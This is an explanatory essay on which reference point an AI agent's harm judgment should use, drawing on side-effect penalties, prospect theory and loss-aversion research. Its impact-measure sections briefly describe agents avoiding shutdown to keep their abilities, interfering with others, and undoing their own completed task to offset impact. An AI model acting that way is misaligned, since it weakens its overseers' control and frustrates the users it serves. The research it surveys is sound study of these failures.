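# Which Reference Point an AI Agent Should Use When Judging Whether Its Actions Made Things Worse

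## What a reference point does in a judgment of harm

A reference point is what people compare an outcome with to decide whether it is a gain or a loss. Any claim that an AI agent made things worse depends on one, even if the speaker doesn't name it, because "worse" means worse than something. An AI agent here is a program that takes a series of steps on a person's behalf, such as placing trades, editing files or steering a robot. Since about 2016, AI safety researchers, who work on keeping such systems from doing damage, have tried to build this comparison into the agent's objective. They call the reference point a baseline. Psychologists and economists have studied which comparisons people make to judge gains and losses, and philosophers have argued over which comparison defines harm. They have not settled on one answer, and changing the reference point can turn a loss into a gain.

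### One portfolio, five verdicts

In an invented case, a user gives an agent a portfolio worth 1,000 euros in a falling market, and the company that runs the agent tells the user to expect 950 at the end. The portfolio is worth 940 just before the agent's last trade and ends at 900. Without that trade, it would have ended at 930. If the agent had never traded at all, it would have ended at 800.

| Reference point | Value | Verdict on the final 900 |
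|---|---|---|
| Starting state: the portfolio as the agent received it | 1,000 | loss of 100 |
| Inaction: the agent never trades | 800 | gain of 100 |
| Present state: the moment before the last trade | 940 | loss of 40 |
| Skipping only the last trade | 930 | loss of 30 |
| Expectation: the figure the user heard at the outset | 950 | loss of 50 |

All five verdicts are arithmetically correct. Comparing the result with 1,000 blames the agent for the fall of the market, which it did nothing to cause. Comparing it with 800 removes the market's effect but lumps all the trades together, which hides the loss from the last one. The earlier trades had put the user 130 ahead of inaction (930 against 800), and the last trade lost 30 of that. The 10 euros between 940 and 930 would have been lost to the market during the final step anyway. The 950 is a number somebody told the user. The portfolio was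 never worth that much and would not have been had the agent acted differently, so any authority the number has comes from the fact that somebody told it to the user.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds roughly that an act leaves a person worse off than one alternative would have and better off than another, and that there is no further fact about whether it simply "harms" them. On this view, one could stop at the table. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, argues against Norcross that we can plainly say an act harmed someone. A user who asks whether the agent did harm presumably wants a plain answer too, and will find a list of five comparisons evasive.

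Other philosophers doubt that harm always means being worse off. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) sets out three options: being worse off than before, being worse off than one would otherwise have been, and simply being badly off. The third option still needs a reference point, but that point is the level of welfare that separates being badly off from being well enough off, rather than the person's earlier or alternative situation.

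### States, actions and doing nothing

To build an agent that judges harm, a designer has to specify exactly what the agent compares. The usual framework describes the world as a sequence of states. At each time step, the agent observes the current state and takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a number called the reward. In the portfolio case, a state would include the holdings and prices, and an action would be an order to buy or sell.

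A no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A designer who has a no-op can describe counterfactuals, which are states that would have come about had the agent acted differently. The 800 and the 930 in the table are counterfactuals. The user can read the 1,000 and the 940 off an account statement, but nobody will ever observe the 800, so someone has to estimate it from a model of the market. In their experiments, which used small grid-shaped simulations, Krakovna and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving the agent something no trader has, a perfect model of what follows from a no-op.

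What counts as doing nothing is also not always clear. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, acknowledges that no-ops, or actions that do nothing, are not always available or meaningful. If the portfolio agent has left a standing order to sell, it can do nothing for an hour and still sell the shares. An idle agent also differs from one that was never switched on. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that the mere presence of an agent can influence its surroundings. Doing nothing can also be disastrous, since an agent that does nothing while driving on a highway will probably crash.

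One response is to settle the matter by agreement. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing the risks of AI agents as an insurer might, under a contract that lists the external things that count, such as ledgers, databases, messages to third parties and security permissions. An action has a side effect if it changes the likely next state of one of those things compared with the no-op, and if the agent alone cannot undo the change freely and instantly, as defined by agreed limits on time and cost. The contract also fixes the no-op in advance for every situation. Otherwise an operator could wait to see the price and then pick whichever no-op made the agent's action look cheapest. The portfolio table shows why an operator might be tempted to do this.

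### The penalty for impact

Krakovna defines a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment that is unnecessary for achieving its objective. Krakovna and colleagues give two examples that show the distinction. In one, an agent has to get from A to B as fast as possible, and a vase stands in the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette. Both agents would break something irreversibly, but the first could go around the vase by taking slightly longer, while the second can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on all irreversible change would protect the vase but also forbid the omelette.

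Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the reward instead. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between those two states as a number, and $\beta$ is the weight on that number.

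Suppose that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each produce a deviation of 1, that the short path gives 1 more reward than the detour, and that the omelette gives a reward of 50. With $\beta$ at 10, each breakage carries a penalty of 10, so the agent walks around the vase but still makes the omelette. With $\beta$ at 0.5 it breaks the vase, and with $\beta$ at 60 it doesn't make the omelette. The formula doesn't refer to anyone's intentions. It separates intended effects from side effects only by comparing reward with penalty, which works as long as the necessary disruptions also bring the larger rewards. If the short path gave 50 more reward than the detour, the agent would break the vase, though doing so would be no more necessary than before.

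A designer using the formula has to decide what to compare with, how to measure the difference, and how much weight to give it. Lindner and colleagues organise their survey of the field around these three decisions. It's easy to attribute a failure caused by one of them to another.

If $d$ were just the size of the difference in euros, a portfolio agent compared with inaction would receive the same penalty for gaining the user 100 as for losing the user 100. Counting only decreases would fix that, but Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had a reason to count increases too. Their measure tracks how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals, and an agent that avoids a shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A measure that ignored increases would not penalize this. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent running a chemical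 plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it picks the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would have released a larger amount of something harmless. A different baseline would not help, because the problem is that the measure treats all waste alike.

Krakovna and colleagues found in an experiment that some faults in an agent's behavior come from the baseline and others from the measure of deviation from it. Their agent had to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, from which nobody could retrieve it, or to the side by a slightly longer route. They tried three baselines. A measure based only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline state failed with all three, because any push made that impossible and so received the maximum penalty. Measures that depended on how much the agent had put out of reach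 succeeded with all three. The baseline did cause other faults, including interference (stopping changes the agent did not cause) and offsetting (undoing the agent's own effects to return to the baseline).

The weight is harder to set than the omelette example implies. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. In their simulations, where reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the episode, any weight above 1 produced an agent that never reached the goal, because the penalty for finishing exceeded the reward. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow, so lowering the weight by a fixed step may turn an agent that does nothing into one that does damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026)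 replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during operation, and offers formal guarantees on how often the agent violates its limits. This is progress on setting the weight, but the designer still has to choose a baseline.

Language-model agents mostly learn without such a penalty. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly considered these agents' side effects during testing, for instance by replacing real tools with a language model that imitates them, so that a risky action shows up without doing damage. A tester who marks an action as damaging is still comparing it with something, usually without writing the comparison down.

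### Three things people call the status quo

The status quo is an ambiguous reference point because the phrase can mean at least three things: the state at the start, the state now, or the course events would take if nobody intervened. In the portfolio case these are 1,000, 940 and 800.

The ambiguity already appears in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988), which showed experimentally that people stick disproportionately with the status quo and described the status quo as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision". Doing nothing and maintaining a decision can require opposite behaviour. An investor who has decided to keep half their money in bonds has to trade whenever prices move, because doing nothing would let the share in bonds drift away from half. A later review, *The psychology of doing nothing* (2003), treated the preference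 for the status quo and the preference for not acting as two separate effects.

Legislators in the United States faced the same problem in 2025, with trillions of dollars at stake. Tax cuts from 2017 were about to expire, and the Senate was considering a bill to extend them. One baseline was current law, which the Tax Policy Center's *TPC Baseline Definitions* defines as the law that will prevail if Congress does not act. Under current law, the cuts would lapse and taxes would rise. The other baseline was current policy, which assumes that the cuts continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025).

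The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) measured the tax portion of the bill against two baselines. Over ten years, it would raise the deficit by nearly 3.5 trillion dollars against the office's own baseline, which follows current law, but lower it by 0.3 trillion against the Senate's baseline, which is adjusted for current tax policy, before interactions with the rest of the bill. The text of the bill was the same in both estimates. Either side could claim to be comparing the bill with how things stood, since one meant the taxes people were paying and the other meant the taxes they would later pay under existing law.

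An agent that chooses among these senses also takes a view about what was good in the world before it arrived. Turner and colleagues make this point about baselines in general. Comparing with the starting state assumes that people have already arranged the world to suit them. Comparing with inaction assumes that the processes under way at the start will keep arranging it that way. Comparing with a world where the agent skips only its latest action assumes that those processes, other people included, go on adjusting to what the agent does. The first assumption is reasonable in a tidy house. The second looks weak in the portfolio case, because the process under way is a falling market that nobody set going for the user's benefit. The 800 is still useful for working out what the agent's trades achieved, but there is no particular reason to treat it as an acceptable result.

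### Which changes are the agent's, and is the user badly served?

People use a reference point to decide which changes the agent caused and whether the person has been badly served. AI safety researchers designed their baselines for the first purpose. In a forum exchange on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a reader wondered whether an impact measure should judge the baseline itself, since the default outcome is sometimes a death. Krakovna, writing as Vika, replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and is used to filter out effects the agent did not cause. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies, the death is not part of the agent's impact.

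That reply is consistent, but it doesn't resolve the reader's worry, because someone who watches an idle agent let a person die will not accept "no impact" as a full account of what happened.

Some philosophers of harm make a similar distinction. On the traditional counterfactual view, an event harms a person if the person would have been better off without it, so one comparison determines both what the event caused and whether the person is worse off. *What it means for an event to harm* uses a causal account, on which an event harms a person if it causes that person to be worse off. This separates the question of what the event caused from the question of what "worse off" is measured against. The paper's own variant measures it against the person's history.

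In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a no-agent baseline to evaluate an agent's performance. The baseline is the value people would get, by their own preferences, if nobody deployed the agent, and any outcome below it counts as detrimental. They note that earlier research on side effects used baselines to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to evaluate performance. They also note that a single reference point shows only whether an outcome is better or worse, not how severe it is. A robot knocking over a vase is detrimental but hardly a catastrophe. So they add a second reference point, the value of a world unrelated to anything people want, and grade an outcome by how far it has fallen from the baseline towards that value. In their worked example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the unrelated world is worth 0, so an outcome worth 3.9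 has fallen about halfway.

By that standard the portfolio agent did well, since 900 is more than 800. The user, who was told to expect 950, may disagree while accepting every fact about what the trades caused. The opposite can also happen. Suppose the market had risen and an untouched portfolio would have reached 1,200. The company told the user to expect 1,050, and the agent delivered 1,100. The trades cost the user 100 euros, but the user has 50 more than expected.

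## How people measure gains and losses in their own choices

A user who ends up with 50 euros more than the company led them to expect, but 100 euros less than if their portfolio had been left untouched, could feel either lucky or cheated. Psychologists and economists have studied such reactions mostly through choices between gambles, where they can control every amount and probability.

Most of this work starts from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 as a description of how people choose when outcomes are uncertain. In the economic theory they were criticising, a person judges a gamble by the total wealth it might leave them with. An offer to bet 20 dollars on a coin toss is then a choice between present wealth W and an even chance of W + 20 or W − 20. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) called this psychologically unrealistic, because people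 faced with a small bet think about winning 20 dollars, losing 20 dollars or staying where they are.

### The value function

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, turned the idea into a formula. If $x$ is the difference between an outcome and the reference point, its value to the person is

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

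The exponent $\alpha$ is below 1, so each additional euro gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman call this diminishing sensitivity. The multiplier $\lambda$ applies only to losses, and a value above 1 means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, which is known as loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman allowed gains and losses to have different exponents, but the median was 0.88 for both. The median $\lambda$ was 2.25.

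With those numbers, the final 900 euros of the falling-market portfolio have the following values. They are in units of subjective value, not euros, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

| Reference point | Difference | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (starting state) | −100 | about −129 |
| 800 (the agent never trades) | +100 | about +58 |
| 940 (before the last trade) | −40 | about −58 |
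| 930 (skipping only the last trade) | −30 | about −45 |
| 950 (what the company told the user) | −50 | about −70 |

A loss of 40 is enough to cancel a gain of 100. So a user who thinks about both the last trade and what would have happened without the agent could be roughly indifferent.

The reference point also affects what the user will want the agent to do next, even between two users who own the same portfolio and have the same attitudes to gains and losses. Suppose the agent can take a gamble that turns the 900 into either 1,000 or 800 with equal chances. For a user who measures from 1,000, keeping the 900 means a sure loss worth −129. The gamble offers an even chance of no loss or a loss of 200, worth about −238, which averages to −119, so this user would rather gamble. For a user who measures from 800, keeping the 900 means a sure gain worth 58, and the gamble is worth 53 on average,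 so this user would rather stop. (These averages count an even chance as exactly one half. In the full theory people give it somewhat less weight, which strengthens both preferences.)

Tversky and Kahneman got their figures from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat payment of 25 dollars. The gambles were hypothetical. In the simplest questions, the students said how large a possible win had to be before they would accept an even chance of losing a given amount. The median student wanted a chance to win 61 dollars before risking a loss of 25, and 202 dollars before risking a loss of 100.

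Another pair of questions shows more clearly that something changes at the reference point. In the first, students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with a gamble in which the possible loss was $50. They wanted the possible win to be $62 larger to make up for the extra $30 loss. In the second, Tversky and Kahneman raised the amounts so that nobody could lose anything. The bad outcome again worsened by $30, from a gain of $50 to a gain of $20, but students wanted only $29 more on the good outcome. The same $30 drop mattered more to them when the bad outcome was a loss than when it was still a gain.

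### How much more does a loss weigh?

Economists still use 2.25 as an estimate of $\lambda$, though it came from only twenty-five students. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, gathered 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102, a range that excludes 2.25. With 1.955 in the formula and 1,000 as the reference point, the portfolio's value is about −112 instead of −129.

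Other ways of combining the evidence give lower figures. The working paper *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown and colleagues, 2021) describes two earlier attempts. Walasek and colleagues used a single model to reanalyse the raw data from 17 articles on gambles with both gains and losses, and found an average of 1.31. Neumann and Böckenholt studied how consumers choose between brands and found 1.49, or 1.73 after accounting for differences between studies. There may also be some publication bias, meaning that journals and researchers favour expected results. Unpublished papers in the larger collection gave estimates about 0.27 lower than published ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

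These results suggest an average somewhere between 1.3 and 2, but individuals vary widely. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) measured attitudes to gains and losses in two different laboratory settings and classified about a quarter of their subjects as gain-seeking, meaning they gave gains more weight than losses. They also cite work by Chapman and colleagues, who found up to 59 percent gain-seeking behaviour in the general population and much less among students. That is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, in which general-population samples showed more loss aversion than student samples. The disagreement matters for anyone building an agent for the public, because most of the public are not students.

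David Gal and Derek Rucker, who study consumers, reviewed the evidence in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Gal and Rucker, 2017) and concluded that losses do not, on balance, tend to have more impact than gains. In *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, an article for Scientific American, Gal wrote that price increases do not change consumers' behaviour more than price decreases do. He also wrote that a message about what people will lose by not buying a product is no more persuasive than one about what they will gain by buying it. Gal and Rucker also argue that much apparent loss aversion is actually a preference for the status quo. For example, somebody who turns down a bet on a fair coin toss may just prefer to leave things alone.

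This last argument has some force against the simplest experiments, where refusing the gamble means doing nothing. It works less well against the pair of questions above, because the students were comparing two gambles and neither option meant doing nothing. In consumer research, Gal's own field, the meta-analysis of brand choice still found an average slightly above 1.

In *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth* (2018), Simonson and Kivetz responded that Gal and Rucker had overstated their conclusion and that some of their evidence was doubtful, but that their overall message was worthwhile. Gal and Rucker replied to their critics in *Loss Aversion, Intellectual Inertia, and a Call for a More Contrarian Science* (2018).

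Critics had complained that researchers studying loss aversion relied on students, for whom the sums at stake might be large enough to justify caution. *Moderating Loss Aversion* (Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) gives the most extensive empirical answer. Its five samples totaled 17,720 people, including more than 3,000 millionaires, and some of the stakes were tiny. In one study, 360 recent car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland decided whether to accept coin tosses that would win them 6 euros or lose them between 2 and 7 euros. A person who accepted a possible loss of 2 euros but refused one of 3 received a $\lambda$, the measure of loss aversion, of 6 divided by 3, or 2.

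People with more knowledge and experience of a subject were less loss averse about it, although on average people at every level still showed some loss aversion. Car buyers who knew a lot about fuel economy, for example, were less loss averse about fuel economy but not about comfort. Older people were more loss averse than younger ones. So a designer who wanted an agent to weigh losses as its users do could not use a single number. An experienced investor and a first-time saver may react differently to losing 100 euros, and the investor may react as a beginner would if the agent deletes their photographs.

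All this concerns how steep the value function is, and steepness can't turn a loss into a gain. Even with $\lambda$ at 1, meaning no loss aversion, the 900 euros would be worth −58 measured from 1,000 and +58 measured from 800. Yet most research on steepness takes the reference point for granted. Brown and colleagues sorted 522 estimates by the reference point the researchers had assumed. Three quarters put it at zero, where the person neither wins nor loses money, and only 18 of the estimates used expectations.

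### Expectations as the reference point

In 1952, long before prospect theory, the economist Harry Markowitz proposed that people judge gains and losses from their "customary wealth", but he admitted that he had no formula for it. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1991 that the reference point is usually a person's current position, but that aspirations, expectations, norms and comparisons with other people can also influence it. That is probably true, but a theory with so many possible reference points can explain almost any choice after the fact. Higgins and Liberman added to this difficulty in *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points* (2018), their reply to Gal and Rucker, by arguing that the status quo is not always neutral and that people may use more than one reference point at a time.

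Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, proposed a definite rule. The reference point is what the person recently expected to happen. Their formula for the total utility of an outcome $c$, given a reference point $r$, is

$$u(c \mid r) = m(c) + \sum_k \mu\big(m_k(c_k) - m_k(r_k)\big).$$

The first term, $m(c)$, is the ordinary benefit of having $c$, regardless of what anyone expected. The sum adds the feeling of gain or loss. The index $k$ runs over the different things a person cares about, such as money and free time, and the person compares each separately with what they expected. The function $\mu$ has the same general shape as the value function, steeper for losses than for gains. A person who gets more money but less free time than expected therefore feels both a gain and a loss, and the loss counts for more than a gain of the same size.

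People are often unsure what will happen, so the model also lets the reference point be a set of possible outcomes with probabilities. If $F$ describes the chances of the actual outcomes and $G$ describes what the person expected, utility is the average over all pairs:

$$U(F \mid G) = \iint u(c \mid r)\, dG(r)\, dF(c).$$

Suppose a user ends with 900 euros, and each euro of gain adds 1 while each euro of loss subtracts 2. If the user was certain of getting 950, the 50-euro loss counts as −100. If the user expected either 800 or 1,000 with equal chances, the 900 is a gain of 100 compared with the first and a loss of 100 compared with the second. The gain counts as 100 and the loss as −200, which average to −50, so the user is disappointed overall despite getting exactly the average of what they expected. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that they know of no evidence on whether people really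 feel this way, or whether relief at avoiding the worse outcome is stronger.

Their everyday examples are more convincing. An employee who expected a salary of 60,000 dollars and receives 50,000 will not see the 50,000 as a large gain over nothing. A person who misses a concert they had expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, though neither has lost anything they owned. A shopkeeper doesn't treat an intended sale as a loss of stock. By the same reasoning, a user who asked the agent to sell shares won't regard their sale as a loss.

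In this model, "recently" means between the time a person first thought about the decision and shortly before the outcome. Somebody who learns five minutes beforehand that a long-expected 100 dollars won't arrive adjusts their beliefs at once, but still feels the loss five minutes later. So if the company had revised its forecast from 950 to 900 on the last afternoon, the user would still have felt that 50 euros were missing. If the forecast had been 850 from the outset, the user would have felt the same result as a gain. Kőszegi and Rabin prove more generally that, for a fixed outcome, a lower reference point makes a person happier.

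Kőszegi and Rabin require a person's expectations to match what that person will actually do, given those expectations. They call this a personal equilibrium. It is a strong assumption, and they describe their reliance on expectations alone as extreme. Deciding how recent an expectation must be also takes judgment.

Their best argument is about how to interpret older experiments, many of which demonstrated the endowment effect. People who have just received an object, such as a mug, value it more than people who haven't. Researchers usually took this as evidence that people measure gains and losses from what they currently own. But somebody who has just received a mug in a laboratory normally expects to take it home, so expectations would explain the result equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to change what people expect without changing what they have.

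### Six rules in Moldova

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020), in *Searching for the Reference Point*, asked which reference point best explained a large number of choices. Their subjects, 139 students and employees of the Technical University of Moldova, each made 70 choices between two gambles and had a one-in-three chance of playing one of them for real money. Those who played earned 330 lei on average, more than half the average weekly salary at the time, and two won about a full week's salary.

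Baillon and colleagues compared six rules for setting a reference point. Suppose a subject chooses between an even chance of 100 or nothing and a gamble that pays 75 with a probability of one quarter and 25 otherwise. Someone who measures from the status quo sees every prize as a gain. Someone who measures from the best guaranteed outcome uses 25, the higher of the two gambles' worst results, and sees ending with nothing as a loss. A bolder person uses 75, the lower of the two best results, so even 25 feels like a loss. The other three rules use the most likely prize, the average prize of each gamble, or the gamble itself with all its possible results, as in one version of Kőszegi and Rabin's model.

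| Reference point | Estimated share of subjects |
|---|---|
| Status quo | 30% |
| Best guaranteed outcome | 30% |
| The gamble itself | 20% |
| The lower of the two best results | 10% |
| The gamble's average prize | 6% |
| The most likely prize | 1% |

The status quo and the best guaranteed outcome remained the most common reference points under other assumptions, together covering 60 to 75 percent of subjects. Baillon and colleagues conclude that at most 20 percent used expectations. That seems slightly low, since their own figures for the two rules based on expectations, the gamble itself and its average prize, add up to 26 percent. They could assign 107 of the 139 subjects to a single rule with a probability of at least one half. The rules also predicted about 70 percent of the choices left out of the estimation. That is about as high as could be expected, because subjects who saw the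 same question twice gave the same answer only 69 percent of the time.

None of the usual baselines in AI safety corresponds to the best guaranteed outcome, which depends on what was available rather than on what happened before or would have happened by default. In the portfolio case, a user who could have sold everything for cash without fees could have been sure of 1,000 at the outset and 940 just before the last trade. These amounts equal the portfolio's value at each moment only because the user could cash out safely. If the money had been locked in at the outset, the portfolio would still have been worth 1,000 on paper, but the guaranteed amount would have been lower.

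The experiment is weaker evidence against expectations than it first appears. Subjects saw two gambles on a screen and chose one a few moments later, so they had little time to form expectations, unlike a user who has spent a year planning around a promised 950 euros. Baillon and colleagues point out that they tested a version of the theory that Kőszegi and Rabin meant for choices with a long delay before the outcome, such as buying insurance. They also left out goals, aspirations and earlier choices, because their method used only the prizes and the probabilities.

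### Changing what people expect

Other experimenters have changed people's expectations directly. Abeler and colleagues (2011) did this with paid work, and Ericson and Fuster (2011) with exchanges of objects. Both found that behaviour changed as Kőszegi and Rabin's model implies. Heffetz and List (2014) also studied exchanges but found much less support for the model, and support from several later tests was similarly weak.

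Campos-Mercade and colleagues think this is because the experimenters all assumed that everyone is loss averse. In the model, loss-averse and gain-seeking people should respond to a change in expectations in opposite ways, so averaging over both groups may cancel the effects. In two experiments with 1,524 people altogether, the researchers therefore measured each person's attitude to gains and losses before changing what that person expected.

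In one experiment, 500 people at the University of California, San Diego, decided how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe for money. They first chose how many rows to do at various rates of pay, some fixed and some uncertain with the same average. A loss-averse person does less work when the rate is uncertain, because the lower rate will feel like a loss, while a gain-seeking person does more. Everyone then made two more decisions. In both, they had a 50 percent chance of earning 20 cents per row, and otherwise they would get either 20 dollars or nothing, however much they had done. In one decision, they had a 5 percent chance of getting 20 dollars and a 45 percent chance of getting nothing. In the other, these chances were reversed.

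The reward for transcribing one more row is the same in both conditions, so a person who measures from the status quo should do the same amount of work in each. For someone who measures from expectations, a good chance of 20 dollars makes a small wage feel like a loss, and doing more work reduces that loss. People did about 26 percent more work when the 20 dollars was likely. The effect tended to be larger for more loss-averse people, although the correlation was a modest 0.18. According to the model, gain-seeking people should have done less work when the 20 dollars was likely, but on average they did slightly more.

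The other, more revealing experiment involved 1,024 people in Bonn. Each person received one of two objects, such as a thermos or a picnic mat, and could keep it or ask to exchange it for the other. In one group the choice was final. In the other group there was a 50 percent chance that the experimenters would make the exchange regardless of what the person wanted, so nobody could count on keeping their object. Campos-Mercade and colleagues had already estimated each person's $\lambda$ from how much that person liked a different object received earlier.

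On average, the threat of a forced exchange had no effect. In the group with a free choice, 38 percent asked to exchange, and the share in the threatened group differed by 0.00, with a standard error of 0.03. But the effect varied with loss aversion ($\lambda$). According to the fitted line, the threat reduced willingness to exchange by about 23 percentage points for a person with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and raised it by about 21 points for a person with a $\lambda$ of 2.5. There would be no reason for this pattern if people measured gains and losses only from what they had, and not also from what they expected.

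This is good evidence that expectations affect the reference point, and it gives a plausible explanation of why earlier studies disagreed. It doesn't show that expectations alone determine the reference point. The effect switched from negative to positive at a $\lambda$ of about 1.5, but the model predicts a switch at 1. Even after accounting for loss aversion, the analysis explained only 2 percent of the variation in who asked to exchange. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that other factors, including the status quo, may also have mattered.

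The Moldovan results are compatible with this, because Baillon and colleagues asked which single rule described each person best. A person who mostly uses the status quo as a reference point can still respond to a change in expectations. Higgins and Liberman's suggestion that people use several reference points at once would fit both studies.

Campos-Mercade and colleagues estimated the San Diego participants' loss aversion a second time, from choices between lotteries. The two sets of estimates were barely correlated (0.09), and the lottery estimates did not predict how people's work changed with their expectations. An agent that learned a user's loss aversion from a few questions about coin tosses would therefore have little reason to apply it to anything else.

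### The value function and an agent's penalty

The penalties that AI safety researchers use treat gains differently than the value function does. Some count only decreases, while others, such as the one by Turner and colleagues, count every change. Applied to euros with a weight of 1, these penalties give the following results.

| Rule | 900 measured from 1,000 | 900 measured from 800 |
|---|---|---|
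| Value function, 1992 estimates | −129 | +58 |
| Penalty for decreases only | −100 | 0 |
| Penalty for all changes | −100 | −100 |

Neither penalty alone looks much like the value function, because neither rewards a gain. But an agent also receives a reward for its task. Suppose that reward is 1 for each euro gained and −1 for each euro lost, measured from the same reference point. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ on decreases only, gaining a euro raises the agent's total by 1 and losing one lowers it by $1 + \beta$. If $\beta$ is 1.25, the agent weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, as the median student did in 1992.

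If the penalty counts all changes, a gained euro is worth $1 - \beta$ and a lost euro still costs $1 + \beta$. The ratio of 2.25 needs a $\beta$ of only about 0.38. At a $\beta$ of 1, gains are worth nothing to the agent, and above that it will avoid making the user any money. A designer who raises the weight to make the agent more careful about losses therefore makes it less willing to produce gains. A penalty for decreases only doesn't have this effect.

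Combining a reward with a penalty is arithmetically similar to Kőszegi and Rabin's formula, which adds an ordinary benefit to a comparison with a reference point. But their comparison is about how a person feels, while the penalties that Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues tested track what the agent can still do, which a user may not care about.

A designer should probably not copy the value function's diminishing sensitivity. The first 100 euros of loss reduce value by 129 units and the next 100 by only 109, which is why the user who measured from 1,000 wanted to gamble. An agent with the same curve in its objective would become more willing to take risks after losing money, to try to get back to where it started. If the penalty is proportional to the loss, a sure loss of 100 and an even chance of losing 200 or nothing are equally bad, so the agent has no such incentive. Kőszegi and Rabin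 doubt that the curve describes people well for very large losses, since each euro matters more to a person who has few left.

### Choosing a gamble and being harmed by someone else

In nearly all of these experiments, the subjects knew the odds, chose for themselves and had only chance to blame for the result. They also had little to lose. Tversky and Kahneman's students answered hypothetical questions, and Baillon and colleagues made every prize positive so that nobody would leave with less money than they came with. For many users of an AI agent, by contrast, the agent picks the gamble, they may not hear about it until later, and their own money or files are at stake.

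The timing also differs, because researchers infer the value function from choices people make before they know the outcome, whereas a complaint about harm usually comes afterwards. Mrkva and colleagues mention a proposed explanation of apparent loss aversion, which is that people overestimate how much a loss will affect their feelings. If so, a user's choices could make a loss look worse than the user will later find it.

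The value function also doesn't depend on how a loss came about. Suppose one user bets 100 euros on a coin toss and loses, and another user's agent makes the same bet without asking and also loses. Measured from each user's starting point, both losses have a value of −129. But the second user has a grievance that the first doesn't, and would have it even if the agent had won. People's judgments of one another also depend on whether someone acted or failed to act, and on whether the treatment was fair. An experiment in which a person chooses between two lotteries can't measure either effect.

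## Comparing with the starting state or with never having acted

The two simplest baselines a designer can give an agent are the world as it was when the agent began and the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. In the falling-market portfolio, these baselines are 1,000 and 800 euros respectively. An agent that uses the starting state as its baseline may stop other people from going about their business (interference). If the baseline is inaction, it may finish its task and then undo the result (offsetting).

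### Two definitions

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, define each baseline in one line. If $s_0$ is the state in which the agent starts and $s'_t$ is the baseline at time $t$, the starting-state baseline is

$$s'_t = s_0$$

and the inaction baseline is

$$s'_t = T_{\varnothing}^{\,t}(s_0).$$

Here $T_{\varnothing}$ is the change in the world over one time step in which the agent takes the no-op, and the superscript means that this change is applied $t$ times. The starting-state baseline stays fixed, while the inaction baseline changes as the world would if the agent took only no-ops. If those changes involve chance, the inaction baseline is a probability distribution over states.

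The starting state has a practical advantage. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) note in *SafeLife 1.0* that it requires no computation, while comparing with inaction requires simulating the whole period in question.

### What an intact vase reveals

Another argument for paying attention to the starting state comes from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019). People have usually been active in a place before a robot arrives, so the condition of the place is evidence of what they want. Suppose Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room, and the vase is still intact. Most careless ways of crossing the room would have broken it, so she was probably careful to avoid it.

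Shah and colleagues turned this into an algorithm. Let $\theta$ be a list of numbers saying how much Alice values each feature of the room, such as broken vases or carpets. The robot considers every history $\tau$ that could have ended in the room it sees, and adds up their probabilities:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

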